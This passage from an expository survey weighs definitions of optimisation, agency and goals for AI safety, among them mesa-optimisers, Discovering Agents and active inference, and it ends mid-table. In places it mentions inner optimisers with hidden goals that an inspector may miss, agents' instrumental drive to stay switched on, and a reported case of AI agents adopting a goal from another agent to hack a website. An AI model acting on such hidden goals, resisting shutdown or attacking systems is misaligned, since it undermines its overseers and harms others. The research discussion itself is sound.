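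Choosing the default is difficult. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive. To measure your friend's optimisation power, you might compare the arrival with what would happen if the friend turned at random. Your actual forecast can't provide this default because it already takes the friend's competence into account. You have to remove that competence from your picture of the world and leave everything else in place. A passage from *Meaning and Agency*, which a commenter quotes under *Optimisation Measures* (2023), concludes that an algorithm for removing it would probably need to detect agents first. The measure could then help people check agents they had already found, but not find new ones.

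Another commenter imagined two buttons, one that creates the best world you can conceive of and one that gives you a taco. Under this measure, pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation, though both are equally easy to press. The measure depends on how good and how unlikely a result is, not on how hard it was to achieve.

### When a goal explains nothing

We can make anything count as an optimiser by choosing the ordering after the event, just as a stone on a hillside behaves optimally under a suitable reward. If we rank the result of thirty coin flips above every other sequence, the coin has achieved 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky replies that a goal belongs in an explanation only if telling someone what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, shortens the total description of what happens. Stating the coin's supposed goal takes as long as writing down the thirty flips, so it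 doesn't shorten the description.

Yudkowsky adds that a system should be described as an optimiser only if no better description avoids talk of optimisation. If a coin always lands on heads, it is enough to say so, without adding that the coin wants to. Talk of optimisation is useful when people can predict a system's narrow final outcome but not its intermediate steps. He accepts that this condition depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind could predict a human being by modelling them as a machine.

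Daniel Filan wanted a definition of optimisation that depends less on the observer. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), he worried that a developer might train a neural network to choose actions without realising that the network itself does optimisation. He wanted a definition that the developer could check against the network's code. A condition about unpredictability would not help this developer, because anyone with the code can compute the network's behaviour mechanically.

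Filan also argues against a wider family of definitions, under which a system optimises something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be without the system. His counterexample, which he credits to Abram Demski, is a bottle cap. The cap keeps far more water in the bottle than would otherwise stay there, but it is only a rigid object made by somebody who wanted the water to stay there. Filan concedes that the example doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of the cap than any description in terms of goals.

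His second example, his liver, is much harder to describe. Without it he would be dead and his bank balance would be lower, but it seems wrong to say that the liver optimises his bank balance. One commenter suggested that a definition should take account of intermediate causes. The liver affects the balance only through Filan's health, so it makes more sense to call it an optimiser of health. The commenter also noted that this rule needs a limit, because otherwise the liver would count as an optimiser of exactly the chemical reactions it carries out.

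### Seven conditions for a measure

*Optimisation Measures* starts from the hope that someone could do for optimisation what Shannon did for information. In its setup, an action replaces the default distribution over outcomes, *p*, with a new one, *p*ₐ, and a utility function *u* scores the outcomes. The post sets out seven conditions for a measure of how much optimisation has taken place:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the measure only slightly.
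2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing.
4. The measure is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Choosing at random between two actions gets the corresponding average of their scores.
7. The measure is interesting and not weird.

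Conditions 2 and 3 are needed because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Condition 6 is equivalent to the measure being an average of scores for individual outcomes, as Shannon's entropy is an average of the information in each outcome. Condition 7 is deliberately informal. An interesting measure would provide information that expected utility doesn't. A weird one would depend on irrelevant details. For example, an earlier proposal measured every utility from the worst possible outcome, so adding a catastrophe with zero probability could shrink the measure to almost zero.

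The impossibility result is that any measure satisfying the first six conditions is just expected utility with a new zero and a new unit. For example, if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two fixed reference outcomes, with *x*₁ the better one, we could use

$$OP = \frac{E_{p_a}[u] - E_p[u]}{u(x_1) - u(x_2)}$$

If the default has an expected utility of 40, the action raises it to 55, and the reference outcomes are 100 apart, the action scores 0.15. This score is valid but adds no information beyond the expected utilities. The theorem doesn't strictly prove that all seven conditions conflict, because condition 7 has no formal statement and a cleverer choice of unit might be interesting. The post treats the theorem as moderately strong evidence that they do.

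Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up condition 6. An action gets credit for the smallest disturbance of the default that would have achieved an equally good result:

$$OP^{+} = \min_{p' \succeq p_a} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p')$$

The minimum is over all distributions *p′* whose expected utility is at least that of *p*ₐ. An action that changes much of the world for a small gain gets a low score, because a much smaller change could have achieved the same gain. A second formula gives negative scores to actions that make things worse.

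Suppose there are only two outcomes, and the good one has a default probability of 50 per cent. An action that raises this to 90 per cent scores 0.74 bits. If you toss a coin to decide whether to take that action or do nothing, the probability of the good outcome is 70 per cent. Under condition 6, the coin toss would score half as much as the action, 0.37 bits, but the formula gives 0.13. An action that makes the good outcome certain scores infinity, which the post allows, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives it one bit.

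Yudkowsky's measure satisfies condition 6 but not conditions 1, 4 or 5. The post gives an example with three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, that are equally likely by default. One action guarantees the 3 and scores 0.58 bits. Another gives an even chance of 0 or 4. It is worth 2 on average, but it scores an average of 0.79 bits because it sometimes reaches the best outcome, which scores the most bits.

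Whether this is a fault depends on what the measure is for. Altair, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, distinguishes optimisation, which only moves things up an ordering, from agency, which needs a utility function. Suppose outcomes rank from A, the worst, to E, the best. Someone choosing between a gamble on B or D and another on A or E has to decide how much better E is than D. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce error, involves no such decision. On Altair's view, conditions about expected utility therefore test for agency rather than optimisation.

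But an ordering supports very few calculations. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) considers a system that passes through many states over time. Ranks don't measure how far apart the states are, so there is no good reason to average them. We can pick a single rank instead, such as the median, but which one to pick is a further arbitrary choice.

### A definition made for a theorem

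Cross and colleagues needed a definition of an optimiser for their theorems on the fragility of value, and they wrote one without looking for a unit of optimising power. They define an optimiser as a rule that takes an amount of optimising power *k*, a target value function *g* and an initial distribution *p* over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. At zero power the distribution stays the same. As power increases, the expected value of the target never falls. As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states that score close to the maximum, and the expected value of the target approaches that maximum. These last two requirements are equivalent when values have upper and lower limits, as they do in all the paper's results.

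Their main example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the probability of each state by *e*^(*kg*) and rescales the results to add up to one. If we apply it to the railway agent that gives a crash the highest value, with all four switch settings equally likely at first, the probability of a crash rises from 25 per cent to 31 per cent at *k* = 1, 70 per cent at *k* = 10 and over 99.99 per cent at *k* = 100. Another optimiser that fits the definition jumps to a best state as soon as *k* is above zero, so we can't interpret a value of *k* without knowing which optimiser it belongs to.

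This working definition is good for proving what happens in the limit. But it takes the target as an input, so nobody can use it to discover what an existing machine is optimising. It also requires a single rule that works for every possible target, and a ball rolling downhill has no such rule.

### Returning to a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint starts from a physical process instead of its result. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations, the "basin of attraction", towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so even when disturbed.

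His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts with a guess of 1, works out which direction reduces the error, takes a small step that way and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the program still arrives at 1.41421, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

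Flint claims that this works for any number the computer can store, but that isn't quite true of his program. A guess of −1 leads to −1.41421, and a guess of 100 leads to about −3,900 and then to ever larger numbers. His definition still holds, since he accepts that every basin has an edge, but the example shows how easy it is to overestimate a basin, even for a program of a few lines.

People building a house are a larger example. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back. Billiard balls don't form an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because a small push leaves it in a new orbit.

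Flint describes optimising systems by three further properties. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A robot moving a vase divides clearly, but a tree doesn't, since no part of the tree is responsible for its growth. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Changing a few cells of the robot's memory could make it move the vase somewhere else, but no such change would make a ball roll to a new place.

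Flint's definition doesn't use Yudkowsky's preference ordering, but it still needs his weights to compare the sizes of sets of configurations. For example, Flint says that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimising system. It tends towards disorder, but almost all of its possible configurations are already disordered, so the target is nearly as large as the basin. Flint doesn't say how much smaller than the basin the target has to be.

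He also acknowledges that any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays, so optimisation is temporary. He suggests either adding a time limit to the definition or assuming an outside source of power.

A later reviewer pointed out that the definition is very close to that of an attractor, a standard idea in the mathematics of systems that change over time. The reviewer also objected that the definition groups AI with bacteria and runaway global warming, which are dangerous for quite different reasons. The reviewer thought it left out learning, which lets an agent reach its goal in many different environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in. In *Defining optimization*, Altair accepts that attractors are optimisers and regards agents as the more interesting kind.

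People can test for this kind of optimisation by disturbing a system and watching whether it recovers. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) does this with Lenia, a simulation in which some patterns on a grid maintain themselves like simple organisms. The paper notes that any one type of disturbance explores only part of the basin. For example, a tester who knocks a robot's arm a thousand times learns little about what happens when its camera fails.

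### Searching for an answer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition most directly aimed at trained AI. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it isn't an optimiser, although its designer was one.

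The training process is an optimiser, since it searches for parameters that do well on the developers' objective. The network it produces may or may not be one. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that runs its own search algorithm a "mesa-optimiser". They stress that the term refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it. Image classifiers have low error because training optimised them for it, but they generally don't optimise anything themselves.

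A network can also act well from habit, having learned what to do in each kind of situation without comparing options. Noughts and crosses needs nothing more, because a few rules are enough for perfect play. To explain why training might produce search instead, Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Training has *P* bits of optimisation power to spend on *N* situations, each of which needs a different policy. It can spend them on habits, or on giving the network the ability to do *x* bits of searching for itself, which costs *f*(*x*). The power available in each situation is then

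$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose each bit of search takes 50 bits of training. In a system that faces ten situations, adding one bit of search means giving up five bits of habit in each situation, so habits are the better choice. With a thousand situations, the loss is only 0.05 bits in each, and search is much better. The model leaves out a great deal, as Hubinger and colleagues say, but it gives a reason to expect inner optimisers in systems that must handle a wide variety of tasks.

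### Five cases

None of the three sources classifies a thermostat, so the verdicts on it, like some of the others here, come from applying a definition to a case its author didn't discuss. Yudkowsky's column includes his condition that no simpler description will do.

| Case | Yudkowsky | Flint | Hubinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling into a valley | No: gravity explains it | Yes, weakly | No |
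| Bottle cap | No: it is just a rigid object | No | No |
| Thermostat | No, for anyone who knows its switching rule | Yes, together with the heater and the room | No |
| Gradient descent | Yes, if its steps are harder to predict than its result | Yes, for the computer running it | Yes |
| Network acting well from habit | Yes, if its success is easier to predict than its actions | Depends on what it controls | No |

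All three definitions exclude the bottle cap, for different reasons. Flint's excludes it because the target is no smaller than the basin. Water inside the bottle stays inside, but a drop placed outside won't go back in. One of Filan's commenters imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on its bottle. Unlike an ordinary cap, it would stay on despite almost anything people tried.

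The thermostat passes Flint's test because the room returns to 20 degrees after someone opens and closes a window. It fails the internal-search test because it compares a temperature with a setting and flips a switch, without considering alternatives.

Flint's answer for the habitual network depends on the system around it. He says a network that identifies faces in a single pass isn't an optimising system. But if a similar network steered a car and brought it back to its lane after every gust of wind, the car and road together would be an optimising system.

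### What an inspector should look for

The disagreement over habitual networks matters much more for safety than the question of whether a ball counts as a weak optimiser. Suppose a network runs a factory effectively from habit. An inspector who looks only for search will report that it contains no optimiser, even though its actions may be changing the world a great deal.

Hubinger and colleagues treat search as special because a system that searches can find new ways of pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations, while habits learned in training only prepare a system for situations like those it was trained on. If the objective is wrong, a searching system may competently pursue the wrong thing. They acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search leads to coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. They also say that a network that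 merely stores the right output for every input can never be an inner optimiser. Yet a large enough table could copy every output of a dangerous searching program, and would be just as dangerous for any input it covered.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition is also hard to apply. Flint's square-root program calculates the value of its objective at each step but never uses it, because the slope is enough to choose the next guess. Deleting that line would not change the program's behaviour. It is unclear whether the shorter program still "explicitly represents" its objective, or whether following a slope counts as search. These questions are harder to answer for a trained network, which has no labelled lines of code to inspect. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that, without a general and precise definition of "optimiser", it would be hard to tell whether a given model is one.

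Flint questions whether an inspector should expect to find an optimiser. When Filan asks about his liver, Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimising system. He compares asking whether one organ is the optimiser to asking which part of a planet and its star is orbiting. If trained networks are more like trees than robots, *Why Agent Foundations?* may be proposing to look for something with no clear location.

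Retargetability could still help. In Flint's example of a robot that pushes a ball to the bottom of a valley, reversing the sign of a few calculations makes it push the ball to the top with the same persistence. If changing a few values in a network redirected its behaviour in this way without making it less capable, that would be good evidence that the network represented a target, whether or not it reached that target by searching. Failing to find such values would be much weaker evidence against a target, since a target could be spread across the entire network, as a tree's genes are copied in every cell.

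The inspector would normally have to run the altered network to see where it went. Filan hoped to avoid running such systems, since one purpose of a definition is to warn people before they run one. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed a definition that made this possible.

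## Agency

Flint's definition of an optimising system includes trees, balls in valleys, and thermostats with their heaters and rooms, none of which most people would call an agent. Bacteria are harder to classify. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes how an *E. coli* cell finds sugar. The cell keeps swimming as long as molecules on its surface detect that the sugar concentration is rising. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube.

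Biologists say that a cell collects information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions. But their models are equations with a few feedback loops, and no term stands for a goal or a belief. Wentworth wants a way to get from the equations to the goals and beliefs, and he has the same problem with trained neural networks. Researchers have tried several ways of deciding when it is justified to describe a system as having goals and beliefs.

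### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat something as an agent when asking what it believes and wants helps us predict it. He called this the intentional stance. It doesn't help much with a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. Newton's laws give us the parabola directly.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a probability. They make one set of predictions by treating the system as a "device", which maps inputs to outputs, and another by treating it as an "agent", which chooses actions to achieve a goal. Suppose the device model gives the observed behaviour a probability of *M*_d and the agent model gives it *M*_g. If the observer initially considers both equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

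$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device model, the triangle reacts only to its last move and what is in the cell ahead. In the agent model, it heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the odds are more than 200 million to one that it is a device. When it goes straight to the magenta balloon, the odds are about 940 to one that it is an agent. It still counts as an agent when it takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would be enough, because that balloon is hard to reach.

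The result depends heavily on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In one run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for another. If agents can have only one goal, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. If they can change goals, the same path gives odds of about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent. The agent model also includes information about the whole map, whereas the device model includes only one cell, so some of the evidence for agency may only show that the triangle has information about its location.

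Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case of agency, because "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". A much clearer case, in their view, is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. It plays well without looking ahead, and "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than the huge list of numbers needed to describe its mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues would not call it an optimiser, since it doesn't search.

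Orseau and colleagues describe their probability as subjective, and the observer's choices matter even more in their general version. If the device model includes every possible program, it also includes programs that plan. Any agent can then be described as a device with a fixed extra penalty for the planner, however long and purposeful its behaviour. The observer can also penalise devices for the time they spend computing, but the agent model's planning is not penalised, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising complicated goals more heavily, for example twice as much. The concept of an agent does not determine how large this correction should be.

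*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) tests its method only in small gridworlds. Other researchers inspired by Dennett doubt that there is a line between agents and non-agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and that doing so is always optional. Under the definition in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences its surroundings.

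### Changing what actions do

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it wanted to reduce the flow of water, so a method that considers only what a system actually does may mistake the rock for an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this objection to Orseau and colleagues in *Discovering Agents*, and add that their method can't work when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, because the description of its behaviour is already as short as it can be. They propose that an agent is a system that would have behaved differently if its actions had affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

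One example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the other way one time in four. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if it tries to go left. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse was going right to get cheese, it will now go left. It should also change direction if the cheese stays on the right but the ice makes it slip three times out of four.

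Two more interventions show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese regardless of where it ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If the experimenter instead makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse should stop responding to the location of the cheese, which would confirm that it was choosing based on the consequences.

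This method can correct mistakes in safety analysis. An earlier proposal tried to stop recommendation systems from pushing people towards extreme views by rewarding predicted clicks instead of actual ones. In theory, such a system had no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers build the click predictor from past data, a change in how people react to content changes the predictor, and therefore what the system recommends. By their test, the system may still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

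The thermostat fails the test because it does not adapt when its actions have a different effect. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, imagines connecting it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the room gets colder, the thermostat turns up the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still. Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat is therefore not an agent, but that the thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently had they known what it would control. They also say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the trained network is not, because the network no longer adapts.

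They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get their goal-directedness from whatever made them. It is less useful to someone inspecting a finished network, who already knows that the training process had a goal and wants to know whether the network learned a different one.

### The giant lookup table

These two approaches judge a system by how it behaves or would behave under other conditions. The agent structure problem is the question of what agent-like behaviour reveals about a system's internals. By agent-like structure, researchers roughly mean a world model and a process that uses it to choose actions. Scott Garrabrant posed the question in 2019, and Wentworth stated his own version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). According to *Agent structure problem*, a page on Dovetail's wiki, the problem became more popular when Wentworth later offered a bounty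 for progress on it.

The standard test case is the table-based agent, which *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* takes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. It chooses each action by looking up everything it has perceived so far in a table. If someone works out what a good agent would do after every possible history and fills the table with the answers, the table-based agent behaves exactly like the good agent, but it has no world model and never compares options. It gets the same score as the agent from Orseau and colleagues. It can also pass the mouse's test, since its table has an entry for histories in which the cheese has recently been on the left.

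The table would be enormous. In the grid with the balloons, the cell ahead can look six ways, so even if a history records only that cell at each step, there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ possible histories of 25 steps. For 66 steps, the length of the slow walk to the blue balloon, there are more histories than atoms in the Earth. Whoever filled in the table would also have to find the right action for each history, most likely by running an agent. Kenton and colleagues could then say that the table together with the process that filled it is an agent.

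Agent-like behaviour doesn't strictly imply agent-like structure, but it might for all or most systems small enough to exist. Dovetail's wiki page describes the claim that a system with agent-like behaviour "probably" has agent-like structure as a "pre-formal conjecture".

Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) asks under which conditions robust optimisation implies agent structure, and whether those conditions occur naturally. If an intuitive standard of robust optimisation turned out to imply one particular structure, he would consider that a good reason to define an agent by that structure. But he says there isn't even a conjecture yet, because a conjecture has to be a statement that someone could try to prove. The paper instead offers a "loose formalism", with large gaps where the definitions should be.

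The world-model theorems of Richens and colleagues don't fill this gap because they concern only an agent's choices. A lookup table that produced the same choices would also satisfy them.

Wentworth calls results of this kind, which describe what evolution, training or competition tends to produce, "selection theorems". He expects a theorem about a badly defined property to need a lot of assumptions and prove little. His example is modularity, the extent to which a system divides into separate parts. Modularity often appears in organisms and seems to appear in neural networks too, but he considers the usual measures of it "hacky". If "agent-like structure" is equally ill defined, researchers may need a better definition before they can prove a theorem about it.

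### Agents as predictors

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats an agent as something that tries to make its predictions come true. The agent has a goal distribution *g*, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. In Levine's version, it prefers policies with a low value of

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}[-\log g(x_t)] - \sum_t I(z_t; x_t)$$

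The first sum measures how surprising the agent's future observations *x* would be to someone who expected them to follow *g*. The second is the mutual information between those observations and the hidden state *z* of the world, or how much the agent expects to learn about *z*. Suppose *g* assigns a 90 per cent probability to feeling warm and 10 per cent to feeling cold. Feeling cold gives 3.3 bits of surprise, and feeling warm gives 0.15. If you have an even chance of feeling cold without a coat and a 10 per cent chance with one, putting on the coat reduces your expected surprise from 1.7 bits to 0.5.

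If agents only wanted to make their observations predictable, they would stay in a dark, quiet room. The standard reply is that the agent judges its observations by *g*, which need not favour dark rooms, and also wants to learn. Levine shows that the first sum alone is equivalent to ordinary utility maximisation, with the logarithm of *g* as the utility function. It is therefore as permissive as the reward functions that made the stone on the hillside optimal, since a stone that "expects" to roll downhill is never surprised.

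Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, avoids this by specifying in advance what an agent wants. In this account, agency arises in systems that minimise

$$A = \alpha L_{\text{curiosity}} + \beta L_{\text{empowerment}} + \gamma L_{\text{mesa}}$$

A curious system seeks situations that it predicts badly so as to improve its model. Empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between a system's actions and its later state. A robot that can reliably reach any of four rooms has two bits of empowerment, and it has none if someone locks it in. The weight β has to be negative, because otherwise minimising *A* would reduce empowerment. The last term covers behaviour that serves the goals of inner optimisers. Kapelko then measures a system's agency by working out what reward its behaviour would maximise and how far that reward is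 from the ideal.

An inspector could use such a number, and Kapelko intends it for detecting inner optimisers. But the evidence for the measure is a table of six instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which help with almost any other goal. Kapelko finds that curiosity and empowerment account for all six, but acknowledges that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds". Kapelko doesn't specify the three weights, and different weights would make different systems the most agentic. The definition also includes a term for inner optimisers, and an inspector would have to fill in that term before using the measure to look for them.

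A thermostat would be far from the ideal because it never explores. A system that pursued one fixed aim might be just as far from it, however competent, and such systems are among those that worry people most.

### A market without a utility function

Wentworth once tried to find the utility function of a financial market. Coherence theorems, as he describes them, imply that if nobody can extract money from a system by trading with it, the system must be maximising the expected value of some utility function. Economists consider financial markets very hard to exploit, so he expected them to have one. He then came across a result called the non-existence of a representative agent, according to which even an ideal market need not have a utility function.

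In his example, the traders in a market start with 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares between them, and end up with 150 of each. The rate at which they will then exchange Apple for Google depends on how they got there, because different routes make different traders rich.

Suppose there are only two traders. One always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and the other does the reverse. If they are equally rich, an Apple share is worth one Google share. If the Apple enthusiast owns five sixths of the wealth, an Apple share is worth two Google shares. The market as a whole holds the same shares in both cases. If it had a smooth utility function over those holdings, it would exchange them at the same rate both times, so it has no such function.

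According to Wentworth, the coherence theorems don't account for this because they assume that preferences don't depend on the past. He concludes that the theorems need updating. People try to describe ideal agents mathematically because real agents should resemble them, so when something that seems to be an agent doesn't fit their description, he takes this as a "pretty strong hint" that the mathematics is wrong.

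One could equally well conclude that only the traders are agents, not the market. The formal approaches don't settle this. A model that predicts the market from a single goal will do badly unless it includes who owns what, which makes it largely a model of the traders. Kenton and colleagues' procedure groups decisions by the utility they serve, so given enough detail it would probably also return a list of traders. Active inference has the same difficulty as the coherence theorems, because a goal distribution over the market's total holdings is a utility function in another form.

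The example shows that a system can be very hard to exploit without having a single goal for an inspector to find. This could also be true of a large group of cooperating AI systems.

### A language model with tools

Developers now connect language models to tools that let them browse the web, run programs and buy things. Levine thinks the intentional stance is increasingly useful for these systems. When one of them books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Some people object that software has no goals and that the goal belongs to the human operator. Levine accepts this for calculators, but points to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, which they got from another AI agent, not a person.

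Such a system is probably an agent by Orseau and colleagues' standard, for the same reason as AlphaGo's network, because "It is trying to book a flight to Oslo" is a much shorter description than a list of its billions of weights. The next instruction may give it a different goal, so the observer has to allow for changes of goal, as with the triangle that changed course.

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss language models, but these models may pass the test that other trained networks fail, even though developers usually freeze the weights before release. One reason Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents is that someone can tell a person in ordinary language that an action now has different consequences. The same is often possible with a language model. For example, a tester could swap the commands for archiving and deleting a file and say so in the instructions. A model that then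 used the old delete command to archive files would have adapted without retraining.

The same model might ignore a similar notice about sending emails, so the answer may differ between kinds of action. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about people, who can act almost entirely as agents in some contexts and be manipulated like tools in others. Passing the test wouldn't show whether the model had considered both commands or had just learned to follow notices.

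Developers first train language models to predict human writing, which makes that writing less surprising to the models. Active inference also involves reducing surprise, but this training gives a model no preferred observations to bring about. If a model has any, they come from later training or from its instructions.

The tester also has to decide whether to test the weights alone, the weights with a particular set of instructions, or a group of models that send each other messages.

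### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can check whether a system is an agent without making choices that the system itself doesn't determine. On their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Checking each of these four conditions requires a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

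An agent's boundary can be drawn in different places. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person explores a room with a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the room. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be the source of its own movement, but that depends on which causes we include. Any system has a goal if we allow trivial ones. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule for choosing the output stays the same.

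Abel and colleagues say that their argument is so far purely philosophical, and they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof. They show convincingly that people have to choose, but they also call these choices arbitrary. That is a stronger claim, because two frames can give different answers without being equally good.

*Discovering Agents* gives an example in which two descriptions of a system's agents are compatible and a third is wrong. Some learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed description contains two agents, an actor that tries to follow the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict accurately. A coarser description contains a single agent that wants reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both as accurate. A third description treats only the critic as an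 agent, which wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. The paper's procedure would catch this mistake.

The comparison with physics suggests that agency could depend on a frame and still be a coherent concept. A train may move at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and be at rest relative to its passengers. Velocity is still coherent because a simple rule converts one figure into the other. If someone found a similar rule for agency, the frame would be one more parameter in the definition, which could still be a true name. Otherwise the frame would be as troublesome as the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

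No such rule exists for agency yet. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's stance could become a principle for choosing the frames that predict or explain the most. Frames chosen this way might still vary between observers, unless Wentworth is right that different minds tend to settle on the same abstractions. In the meantime, anyone who says a system is or isn't an agent should say which frame they are using. Otherwise, a developer could draw the boundary around the frozen weights and claim that the product contains no agent.

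### Definitions for policy

Governments can't wait for a theorem before deciding which products to regulate. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, grades agents on several dimensions instead of trying to separate them from everything else. These dimensions include the complexity of an agent's goals and its generality, which ranges from specialising in a single task to being able to move between fields. An agent that scores high on both may be able to replace human labour, which gives governments good reason to pay attention to it whether or not it searches internally.

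*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) draws its list of attributes from 21 scholarly works. The attributes include pursuing complex goals and coordinating with other agents. The paper also repeats Russell and Norvig's remark that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own experience. By that standard, a thermostat has almost no autonomy. Kenton and colleagues also note that a thermostat relies on its designers, but they count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent.

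These gradings suit their purpose, and officials can revise them when products change. They are less suitable for finding hidden goals, because a regulator has to know a system's goals to rate their complexity, and will normally rely on the task the system appears to be doing. An inner optimiser with a different goal would get the same rating as an honest system. Companies might also try to avoid strict rules by dividing one general agent into several narrow ones.

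Levine's survey, dated September 2026, shows that mathematicians are still far from a replacement. It describes agency as a matter of degree, rising from a thermostat through a chess engine to a human who chooses and revises goals over decades. Levine leaves open what exactly increases along this scale. "Pending a definition", Levine suggests measuring time horizons, as METR does. On METR's software tasks, these have risen from seconds to about sixteen hours since 2019. But a system's horizon may grow because it knows more or makes fewer mistakes, so a longer horizon doesn't necessarily make it more of an agent. Levine wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure what an AI system wants and believes, or to establish that it wants and believes nothing.

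## Goals

People who worry about AI agents mostly worry about their goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes these agents as systems that have goals in the external world and do whatever they believe will best achieve them. Almost any such goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, since a robot can't fetch coffee after someone has turned it off. This argument requires very little information about what the goal is, but the goal must concern the world outside the system and still guide the system's choices in situations its developers never tested.

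The standard formal candidate for a goal is a utility function. Levine states the classic theorem behind it, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem places four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries, such as an even chance of an apple or nothing. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and its preferences never form a cycle (transitivity). A tiny change in the probabilities doesn't reverse its preference (continuity), and neither does mixing both lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion (independence). An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Its preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit.

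### A trader who goes round in circles

The theorem does not show that a real agent will meet the four conditions. Coherence arguments are meant to fill this gap. According to these arguments, if an agent's choices fit no utility function, someone can lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

Suppose a trader prefers a banana to an apple, a peach to a banana, and an apple to a peach, and will pay £1 for any swap it likes. It starts with an apple and £10.

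| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
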